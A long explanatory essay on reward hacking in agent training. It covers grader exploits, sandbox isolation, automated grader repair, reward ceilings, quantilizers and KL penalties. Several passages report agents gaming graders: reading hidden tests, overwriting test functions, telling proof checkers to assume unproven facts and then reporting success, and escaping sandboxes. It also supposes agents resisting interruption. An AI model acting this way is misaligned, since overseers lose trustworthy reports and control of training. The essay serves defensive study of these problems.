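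The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025. In spring 2026 some of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that it returned to freeways in July. On November 11, California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state cited two events, one in which three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and one in which another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere.

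A second recall followed, covering about 4,500 cars. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times since October 1. Three of those entries were on November 9, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from such closures.

All of this is consistent with the crash statistics. Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash count. Entering a closed lane is a hazard, and whether it leads to a loss depends on who is working there. The incidents also don't show that Waymo is worse than human drivers on freeways, since they come without a human rate for comparison.

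The incidents do show that a system can have a good record in one environment and a recurring fault in another, and that a repair may not work. They also weaken the assumption that trials are independent. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so 1,000 cars do not provide 1,000 independent tests of how the system handles an unfamiliar situation. In Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, links the errors to Waymo's move towards a system that learns driving from examples instead of following written rules. He thinks such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual context. This is an outside expert's opinion, and the incidents alone cannot confirm it.

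### When the agent looks for the flaw

So far, the inputs have come from an environment where their frequency does not depend on the controller's faults. Rain, for example, does not fall more often because a network handles it badly. Reinforcement learning removes this independence when the fault is in the grader, because training favours whatever earns more reward, including behaviour that the grader scores too highly by mistake.

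Suppose the coding agent's grader has a flaw that one attempt in 10,000 exploits by accident. An engineer who inspects 1,000 attempts before training has about a 90% chance of seeing no exploit, in which case the rule of three gives an upper limit on the exploit rate of three in 1,000. That limit is correct for the agent before training. But if the agent makes 10,000 attempts during training, there is a 63% chance that at least one exploits the flaw and earns the reward, which makes similar attempts more likely. If each later round of training multiplies the odds of an exploit by 1.5, the odds will be about even after 23 rounds. These numbers are invented, but MiMo-V2.6's developers reported the same tendency.

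The formula for $P(t)$ no longer applies, because $p$ is not constant. Butler and Finelli mention in a footnote that when the probability of failure changes over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. This requires even more testing than the constant case, which Butler and Finelli had already found impractical. They were thinking of programs whose condition changes during a mission. The failure rate of an agent in training is even harder to estimate, because it tends to move in one direction as the agent learns to exploit whichever flaw earns the most reward.

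Training also affects AND gates. If the agent loses the reward for exploits that a monitor catches, training leaves the exploits that the monitor misses. A monitor that stopped 999 out of 1,000 exploits at the beginning may stop almost none of those that remain. The correct figure for the gate is the probability that the monitor fails *given* that an exploit has occurred, and training raises this probability.

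Security engineers, who are used to this problem, do not rate a lock by the chance that a random key opens it, because a burglar can try many keys. A fault tree can still show which flaws, alone or together, would let the coding agent collect a reward it had not earned. But if the agent can reach a flaw and gain from it, it is prudent to assign that flaw a probability of 1 in the tree, unless the engineer can remove it or put it out of reach.

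## Securing the grader and the environment that computes the reward

The grader needs the same care as any other safety-critical part, since the agent can gain reward by exploiting any flaw it can reach. There is no clear point at which this work is finished, because some sensor or circuit has to compute even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent with enough freedom to act could in principle tamper with that device.

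The cruise controller can influence the simulator that computes its reward only through the acceleration it outputs, whereas the coding agent often runs its commands on the same machine that runs its tests.

### What has to hold

The coding agent must not be able to write to the reward, read the answers or alter the test harness, the code that runs the tests. The grader must also accept only work that satisfies the task. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides these requirements more finely and adds two more, one on failures and one on what carries over between runs.

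| Condition | A breach by the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Protected information stays hidden | It reads the hidden tests or the published fix |
| The agent controls nothing that belongs to the grader | It edits the test harness |
| Only declared outputs reach the grader | An extra file travels with the repair and changes how the tests run |
| The score comes from the grader | The training program reads a results file that the agent wrote |
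| Failures count as failures | The tests crash and the grader records a pass |
| Nothing leaks through logs or leftovers | A file from an earlier run reveals what the tests expect |
| An accepted result means what the designer intended | The repair works only for the tested inputs |

The researchers wrote the first six conditions as a formal model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. A program searches every state the model can reach to check that a safe configuration never leads to a breach, that an honest agent can still earn the reward, and that switching on a vulnerability does lead to a breach. The last check is similar to looking for single-event cut sets in a fault tree. The results hold only for the model, so someone still has to show that the real permissions and network rules behave as modeled. The model records the seventh condition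 as a question for a reviewer because no access rule can enforce it.

### Isolation and least privilege

Developers usually run a coding agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe how they secured 147 training environments for a model that works in teams. Their agents had administrator rights in the sandbox and could rewrite almost any file, including the programs an engineer would use to look for tampering. The researchers therefore trusted nothing inside it. They kept reference answers on a separate server, brought in hidden tests only for grading, and enforced network rules from outside the sandbox.

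The researchers also listed the sandbox's tools and test inputs at the start and compared a later list against the first, using a timestamp that the agent cannot reset. Programs inside the sandbox produce the later list, so an agent could evade the check by replacing several of those programs together. The researchers had not seen an agent do this.

*Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for hidden tests. After the agent finishes a repair, the system extracts the agent's code changes, applies them to a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there. Any other changes the agent made to the original sandbox do not carry over.

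A model can get the answers even when the test files are hidden. In 60 of Zarov and colleagues' environments, some form of the reference answer reached the model, mostly through feedback, error messages or other data attached to results. One environment listed every hidden test by name after each failed attempt.

*Least privilege* means giving each part only the access its job requires. Zarov and colleagues cut off the sandbox's network access where they could. For tasks that need to download software packages, they wrote rules for individual sites and addresses, allowing the packages but blocking the task's own code and copies of it elsewhere.

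Zheng and colleagues traced known exploits in 178 tasks and asked which ones each precaution would have made impossible. A separate grading environment removed the exposure in 82–95% of affected tasks for each of the first four conditions in the table. Running the agent without administrator rights removed about half of the exposure to reading hidden information or altering the grader. Blocking the network removed only 2%, because most of these exploits were local.

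That last figure probably understates how much network rules help once the local routes are closed. In one group of tasks, Zarov and colleagues deleted the fix from the project's version history. A later audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded it from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

Isolation had no effect on how graders handle failures. Zarov and colleagues found a database server, supposedly written in Rust, that just started a Python program. A restricted environment should have prevented this, but it had never worked, and the grader had run the submission without it and without reporting the failure. A grader has no obvious fail-safe state in such cases. If it refuses to grade, an agent could break the restriction to avoid being graded. Recording a zero may discourage honest work, because training treats the zero as a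 real result.

The sandbox can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models got outside their test environment during a July 2026 evaluation to obtain answers.

### How many graders can be exploited

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They told three leading models to pass each task's checks without doing the task, and did not show them the grader's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89 (53%).

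A language model classified which passes were hacks, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand. The audit measures what agents can do when told to cheat, not how often they cheat unprompted. More attempts or a stronger attacker could find exploits in some of the other 78% of tasks.

Some of the exploits required no tampering. In one task, the agent had to write a script to diagnose failing disks. Its script ignored the diagnostic data and based its reports on file names such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd", and the grader accepted the reports.

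### The repair loop

Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic method for repairing graders. It first moves the grader into its own sandbox and runs a known solution to find which files the grader needs. One model, the hacker, then reads the grader's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. If the hacker succeeds, another model, the fixer, proposes a repair.

The system accepts a repair only if it passes three checks: a reviewer confirms that the repair has not weakened the tests or changed the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can solve the task without hints. The hacker then attacks the repaired grader, for up to 15 rounds.

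A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made the repairs, and the results were tested against three stronger models. The figures below are percentages of attempts by Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Grader | Honest solutions accepted | Attacks succeed, no hints | Attacks succeed, published exploits as hints | Attacks succeed, grader's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
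| In a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

A weaker model can therefore give a grader useful protection against a stronger one, but much of that protection depends on the attacker not knowing how the grader works. Separation alone more than halved the success rate of attacks without hints, but hardly affected an attacker who could read the code. That attacker still succeeded in most attempts after all the repairs. On two other collections of tasks, its success rate fell from 98–99% to 74% and 81%.

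An agent in training does not normally see the grader's code, but it makes many attempts and learns from each reward, so it may gradually discover what it could have learned by reading the code. The more pessimistic column is therefore the safer guide for training. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested the loop during reinforcement learning.

Removing the checks on repairs slightly reduced the success rate of attacks by an agent that could read the code, to 57.5%, but it also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed, to 71.2%. Both rates matter, because a grader that rejected every attempt would block all attacks but an agent could learn nothing useful from it.

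### Why closing one hole leaves others

In one Terminal Bench task, the agent had to repair Astropy, an astronomy library. At first, the agent could submit its own tests in place of the real ones. After the fixer stopped this, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on. The fixer wrote a new function, and the hacker overwrote that too. Later attacks supplied invented answers, skipped tests or ended the program early. Each of the fixer's patches was sound, but the tests still had to run code written by the agent, which gave the agent more ways to interfere.

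Zarov and colleagues found the same pattern in a task to build a C compiler. Agents had a set of practice programs and a working compiler, and the grader tested their submissions on copies of those programs with the variables renamed. One agent stored the correct outputs in a table that ignored variable names. The table matched all 518 renamed programs, and the agent scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. Rewriting the programs more deeply made the table miss 98.6% of the time. The researchers advise fixing the property that allows an exploit rather than its symptom, and the complete solution here is to generate new programs for every test.

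Graders can also reward doing nothing. In a task to build an interpreter, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. An engineer can catch this with little effort before training by submitting empty, constant and always-failing answers and checking that they score about zero.

Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the training run. They had audited the environments beforehand, but they first found many kinds of problems by watching the agents. Hazard analysis and code review reduce surprises, but the grader also needs inspection throughout training.

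That inspection works better with records from outside the agent. Zheng and colleagues' tool uses logs of file access, submissions and rewards to determine whether an agent exploited a task or only had the opportunity to. It gave a verdict on 87.5% of 144 test runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It labeled none of the deliberate exploits as clean. A language model given only the agent's transcript and the task's result was correct 36% of the time.

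### Proving the ordinary parts correct

Amodei and colleagues suggested that it might be possible to build a small, highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of the agent's behaviour reasonable, but they did not say how to build one. The closest thing an engineer can build now is a core of ordinary software around the agent: the operating system that separates programs, the network filter, and the code that moves the agent's work to the grader and records the score. Unlike the parts of a neural network, each part of this software has a stated job, so an engineer can write down what it must do and prove that it does. A later section covers the methods that neural networks need.

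Such proofs used to be too expensive for most projects. seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, has about 200,000 lines of proof scripts (Zhang et al., 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*). AI has greatly reduced the cost. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). They designed the approach, and the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof and supporting definitions. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers. It uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel.

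Two other papers report similar results. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, had an agent prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a widely used system for reasoning about concurrent programs. The agent used about 380 hours of model time and had no expert help, although people had already written the statements to be proved. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, estimates that agents reduced the human effort of verifying security software by a factor of 20 to 40, based on one rough comparison of six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer.

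Proof also makes it easier to change software safely. When the xv6 code changed, the agents typically needed about 35 minutes to update the proof, which is less time than the long trial run that Littlewood and Strigini wanted after every repair.

The xv6 theorem covers one of the conditions for a secure grader almost directly. An unverified program running in xv6's sandbox cannot modify any files except those already open to it. But the theorem does not rule out one program obtaining information from another, so an agent might still be able to read the answers. The guarantee also depends on the hardware model, the proof checker and the statement of the theorem being correct, and that statement takes 4,627 lines of definitions in addition to the processor model. Training systems do not run on xv6, and their software is much larger.

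A proof checker is also a grader, and agents have tried to get around it. One of Philipp's agents told the checker to assume facts it could not prove, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from checking. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, an agent submitted a mathematical proof with a setting that turned off the final check, and a grader running in a separate environment gave it full marks.

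### Why "done as intended" is hard to specify

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Philipp's agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The error appeared only when the software tried to communicate with an existing SSH program. SSH has a published standard to check the specification against, but a request to repair a fault does not, because the person making it cannot list every acceptable repair or every unacceptable way of producing one.

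Testing an agent's output is sometimes not enough to detect cheating. In another of Zheng and colleagues' cases, an agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers online, converted them to the required format and passed all ten tests. No test of the submitted file could have detected this, because an honest agent could have submitted the same file.

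Engineers can state some of their intentions as rules about how the work is done. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied tasks in which the reward accurately measured useful work, but breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on the use of an outside service, earned more reward than any permitted strategy. On one task, a small language model came to break the rule profitably in 97.9% of attempts, although only a quarter of its training tasks contained a conflict between rule and reward.

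Shen's remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward if the record shows any violation. If $V_s$ is the best reward available by breaking a rule and $V_c$ the best available without, obeying the rules pays better when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

On 32 new tasks, the model trained with the penalty completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on reward alone. Both models did all the required work. The penalty requires a written rule, a record that shows when the agent breaks it, and a limit on how much the agent can gain by breaking it.

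## Setting a ceiling on reward

A *reward ceiling*, an upper limit on the reward per step or in total, restricts how much an agent can gain by breaking a rule. If following the rules yields a reward of 10 and no run can yield more than 20, any penalty above 10 outweighs the gain from a violation that the engineer detects. The ceiling also reduces the reward that some undetected hacks can yield.

### Forms of ceiling

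A per-step ceiling $B$ replaces each reward $r_t$ with

$$r'_t = \min(r_t, B)$$

A total ceiling $C$ applies to the whole run. Many training algorithms expect a reward at each step, so the engineer can pay only the amount by which each step raises the capped total:

$$r'_t = \min(S_t, C) - \min(S_{t-1}, C)$$

Here $S_t$ is the sum of the original rewards up to step $t$. Once that sum passes $C$, the agent receives no further reward. The agent should be able to observe how much reward it has received, since the same action yields different rewards before and after that point.

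A per-step ceiling of $B$ also limits the discounted total reward to $B/(1-\gamma)$, but this limit is loose. With the cruise controller's discount factor of 0.999, an endless run could earn up to 1,000 times the ceiling.

*Smooth saturation* bends the reward towards the ceiling instead of cutting it off. A common choice is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$:

$$r' = B\,\sigma(r - r_0)$$

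The curve is steepest at $r_0$, where a response receives half of $B$. A response 2 points above $r_0$ receives 88% of $B$, and one 5 points above receives 99.3%. A higher score always earns more, but the difference soon becomes negligible.

Some rewards already have a ceiling. A coding agent that earns 1 for passing its tests can't earn more, and a cruise controller that receives only penalties can't score above zero. Adding a ceiling matters when the score is open-ended, as in the compiler task from the previous section, where an exploit scored 1,247 and the best honest attempt scored 289. A ceiling of 289 would have tied the exploit with that attempt, but the exploit would still have beaten every other honest attempt.

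### A gamble worth 100

Suppose that honest work pays 10 for certain. The agent can instead try a trick that pays 1,000,000 with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise pays nothing. These figures are invented. On average the trick is worth

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100$$

An agent that maximises expected reward should therefore try the trick every time, although it will almost always fail. With a ceiling of 20, the trick's expected reward is only 20/10,000 = 0.002, while honest work still earns a reward of 10.

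The ceiling does not have to be precise, because in this case any value below 100,000 makes honest work the better choice. In general, if honest work pays $h$ and the ceiling is $B$, a gamble that succeeds with probability $p$ is worth at most $pB$, so it can't beat honest work unless

$$p > \frac{h}{B}$$

With a ceiling of 20, a gamble has to succeed more than half the time to be worthwhile. Lowering the ceiling towards 10 rules out all gambles except those that succeed almost every time.

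### Hacks that a ceiling does not stop

A ceiling does not affect a reliable hack that yields the ordinary reward of 10, such as Amodei and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Similarly, a coding agent that copies the published fix receives the same reward as one that makes an honest repair, so only a better grader can distinguish them.

A per-step ceiling also fails when the agent can add steps. An agent that collects a reward of 20 a thousand times earns 20,000 without exceeding the limit. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models rewarded for each step of their reasoning could earn a very high total by repeating unnecessary steps.

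The paper proposes two remedies. The first, Clip, caps each step's reward at a threshold η and then subtracts the threshold:

$$r' = \min(r, \eta) - \eta$$

Most steps then receive zero and poor steps receive less than zero, so repeating steps does not raise the total. The second, Delta, gives each step the difference between the rewards of neighbouring steps. The intermediate terms cancel in the sum, which limits the total however many steps the model writes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists both as protection against repetition and needless length.

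A ceiling can also apply to one part of a reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes training a model with a bonus for varied solutions, given only when they are correct. The bonus has a fixed upper limit, so the model can't increase its total reward by pursuing variety at the expense of the task.

### Whether a bounded agent would stop

A common objection to total ceilings is that an agent may take extreme measures to make earning the maximum more certain. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of earning the maximum reward of 20. Its expected reward is 19.8, and it can gain the other 0.2 only by reducing the risk of failure. It could check its work again, but it could also make spare copies of itself or prevent people from interrupting it. Even with a ceiling, a perfect maximiser would take any action that improved its chances, however slightly.

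One response is to penalize effort. Raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.18 to expected reward, so with a penalty of 0.01 per command, the agent should not spend more than 18 extra commands on it. However, the penalty has to cover whatever the agent would use. If it can disable a monitor with a single command, a per-command penalty reduces its reward by only 0.01.

The engineer can also end the run when the agent reaches the ceiling, and make its reward final. The agent then has no later reward to protect, though it still has a reason to make sure it reaches the ceiling.

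A third reply is that trained agents are not perfect maximisers. Training responds only to detectable differences in reward, and in this example it would take roughly 500 attempts of each kind to distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.9% with reasonable confidence. This is reassuring for a small training run, but less so for one with millions of attempts. The disagreement is largely about how closely a trained agent resembles the ideal one in the objection, which cannot be determined by calculating the effects of a ceiling.

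A designer might instead ask for an agent that accepts any plan above some standard, which theorists call *satisficing*. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that such an agent might build a maximiser, since that is a very effective way to meet a standard. The summary then introduces a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, that may avoid this problem.

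### Quantilizers

Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) limits how hard the agent optimises, not how much reward it can get. The designer starts with a base policy that behaves acceptably, such as a distribution over the actions a person might take. The agent ranks those actions by expected reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of choosing the best. Each action's chance of being picked from that fraction is proportional to its probability under the base policy.

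This gives a guarantee about harms that nobody included in the reward. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base policy and $c(a)$ its cost, which can be anything that is never negative. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ makes an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

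With $q = 0.1$, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base policy, and with $q = 0.01$ at most 100 times. This bound holds even if the designer does not know what the cost is. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected reward.

Suppose that a trusted coding model tampers with its tests once in 10,000 attempts and that tampering always earns the highest score. An engineer who generates many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one will select a tampered attempt about 10% of the time with 1,000 attempts, 63% of the time with 10,000, and almost always with 100,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ selects a tampered attempt at most 0.1% of the time, however many attempts the engineer generates.

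A quantilizer can also avoid building a maximiser if the base policy would very rarely do so, but this guarantee depends on the quality of the base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable risk. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while raising the risk, and failure may come suddenly. The essay adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers too.

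The guarantee also weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If a coding agent quantilizes each of 20 commands separately with $q = 0.1$, the bound on harm from the whole sequence is $10^{20}$ times the harm expected from the base distribution, which is too large to be useful. Quantilizing complete attempts keeps the factor at 10, but the engineer must generate and grade whole attempts before using any of them. MIRI notes that quantilizing is also weak when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

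The same idea helps when the reward signal is faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an environment in which the agent observes a false reward in some states, called corrupt states. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may settle in a corrupt state. An agent that instead picks at random among the states with high observed rewards has an average loss close to zero when corrupt states are rare.

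### Ceilings in language-model training

The most direct tests of reward ceilings come from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns from those comparisons to score responses, and a language model is trained to produce responses that score higher. The reward model's scores are imperfect and have no upper limit, so they are a natural place for a ceiling.

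In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. Their reward model matched the recorded preferences on about 70% of test pairs. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm in which a second network, the *critic*, learns to predict future reward.

They first tried fixed ceilings, including $\min(r, 5)$. Lower ceilings reduced the reward model's score but improved the *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. The judge was another language model, DeepSeek-V3.

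They then tested a sigmoid of the reward minus a reference reward:

$$r' = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the starting model's response to the same request. The trained model is identical to the starting model at first, so the difference between their scores is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest. The sigmoid of this difference is the probability that the reward model assigns to a person preferring the new response to the reference. By default the researchers averaged over ten reference responses, but one worked about as well. A sigmoid without a reference did substantially worse.

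The table shows results after one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The win rates adjust for response length, and the last column is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to the running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
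| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of reward minus reference | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The model trained on the unshaped reward almost always lost to the model it started from. It had learned to write long, incoherent responses full of words that the reward model scored highly. For example, its response to a request for slides about aerospace electronics included "celestial gardens" and "enchanting architectural mosaics". The two successful methods, min-max and sigmoid, both kept the reward between 0 and 1. During a second epoch of training, the min-max model's win rate declined, while the sigmoid model's stayed high.

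The ceiling helps partly because the reward model is least reliable at the top of its scale. Its predicted preferences matched the judge's up to about 80%, but above that they were a poor guide to quality. A sigmoid gives the language model little extra reward for going further into that range. Bounded rewards also make the critic's predictions easier to learn, which prevents very large and unstable updates.

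These results show that bounded rewards can prevent a collapse, but Fu and colleagues found little improvement in the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) of each run. An engineer who stopped the unshaped run at the right moment could have had a model almost as good.

### Why the moving clip failed

A model trained with rewards clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean did no better than one trained on unshaped rewards. Fu and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the ceiling depends on the rewards it is supposed to limit. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the ceiling is 3. If hacking raises the mean to 8 and the standard deviation stays the same, the ceiling rises to 9.

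The min-max version also uses running values, but always rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. This makes it sensitive to outliers, because one extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow range. A very high score, for example, raises the maximum and reduces what the other responses earn. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest that this sensitivity caused the method's uneven results in their experiments, which used a reward to steer a model's word choices without retraining it.

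Wang and colleagues also found that a plain fixed ceiling can make steering less effective. In one test, steering with the full reward raised the average score from 2.95 to 3.10, but steering with a capped reward raised it only to 2.96, because the cap made excellent responses worth no more than acceptable ones. With a different steering method, the capped reward did slightly better than the full one (3.29 against 3.26). A sigmoid with a threshold chosen for each request did best with both methods, scoring 3.37 and 3.40. However, these scores come from the same reward model that did the steering, so they are reliable only if that model rates responses accurately.

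### The smaller effect under GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It generates several responses to each request, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with an unshaped reward on four models trained with GRPO, and found that the sigmoid's benefits were smaller than under PPO.

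With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate of the run without reward shaping fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward model's score rose, while the run with sigmoid shaping ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, neither run collapsed, and the unshaped run finished slightly higher, at 84% compared with 81%. The researchers think this supports their view that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from stabilising the critic.

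GRPO's rescaling of rewards may be a further reason. Suppose a group has five attempts, where four honest ones earn 10 each and one takes the gamble described earlier and wins 1,000,000. After rescaling, the winner's advantage is 2 with or without a ceiling of 20, because rescaling removes the size of the gap. In the far more common group where the gamble fails and earns nothing, its advantage is −2. Training therefore discourages this gamble even without a ceiling.

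A ceiling can also stop learning under GRPO. If every response in a group reaches it, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. The ceiling therefore has to be high enough that rewards vary within most groups. Neither the ceiling nor the rescaling helps against a reliable hack, which gets the highest reward in nearly every group that contains it.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference policy

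Developers often limit optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them than the old one. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. As Wang and colleagues explain, the best policy for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output $y$ by a factor that depends on its reward:

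$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every reward lies between 0 and $B$, then $Z$ is at least 1, and no output can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was. A ceiling combined with a KL penalty therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, with $e^{B/\beta}$ in place of $1/q$.

The guarantee may be worthless in practice. Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward had a maximum of 1 and their penalty coefficient β was 0.005, which gives a factor of about $e^{200}$, so something other than this bound must have protected their model. Limiting the factor to 10 would require a β of about 0.43, which would allow the model to learn much less.

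Without a ceiling on reward, a penalty on divergence can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied rewards that equal the true value plus an error. They proved that if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no improvement in true value. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error.

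Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy can add 10 to its average reward by producing an error of at least 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts, with a divergence of about 0.01. Producing an error of at least 1,000,000 once in 100,000 attempts adds the same amount, with a divergence below 0.0002. For a fixed gain, the penalty approaches zero as the hack becomes rarer and more extreme.

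The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested in 2024 did not seem to have this problem. Scores from two small models looked roughly like a normal distribution, which has light tails. When the researchers searched for text that one model scored highly, they found nothing that a policy could easily exploit. They warned that future rewards might be heavy-tailed, partly because many real-world quantities are. A coding agent's score for how fast its code runs could plausibly be heavy-tailed if a timer bug can make a run appear nearly instant.

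A ceiling on each reward removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a ceiling on the *average* reward does not. Once the average is high enough, the policy gains little from more reward. It can then reduce the penalty by mostly returning to its starting behaviour, with a few extreme outputs to keep the average high.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that the penalty also restrains the model unnecessarily, keeping it near its starting point even where the reward model is reliable. They separated responses that resembled the reward model's training data from those containing a word choice that the data did not support. The reward model picked the better response 75.9% of the time in the first group and 58.1% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. Their method assigns the lowest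 possible value to unsupported choices and leaves the values of the others unchanged.

### Early stopping

The simplest limit on optimisation is to end training before reward hacking begins. The reward can't show when to stop if it keeps rising while quality falls, and the number of steps is not a reliable guide either. In Fu and colleagues' PPO runs without reward shaping, hacking began after about 10,000 steps with Gemma2-2B but after about 1,500 with the larger Gemma2-9B.

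A ceiling on reward makes it easier to decide when to stop training. When a sigmoid capped the reward, the reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so the researchers could use the plateau as a signal to stop. The win rate also stayed high for longer, which makes the exact stopping point less important. An engineer should still check the win rate with an independent judge, since a hack that earns ordinary rewards can produce the same plateau.

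### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

It would be better to find a simple reward that the agent could safely maximise without any of these limits. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never possible in the strict sense. They call a true reward and its proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

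where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, a change of policy can improve the proxy while making the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean three rooms of equal value. If its reward counts only two of the rooms, this proxy reward is unhackable among policies that always clean a fixed set of rooms. If the reward counts only one room, the proxy is hackable, because it rewards cleaning that room alone more than cleaning the other two.

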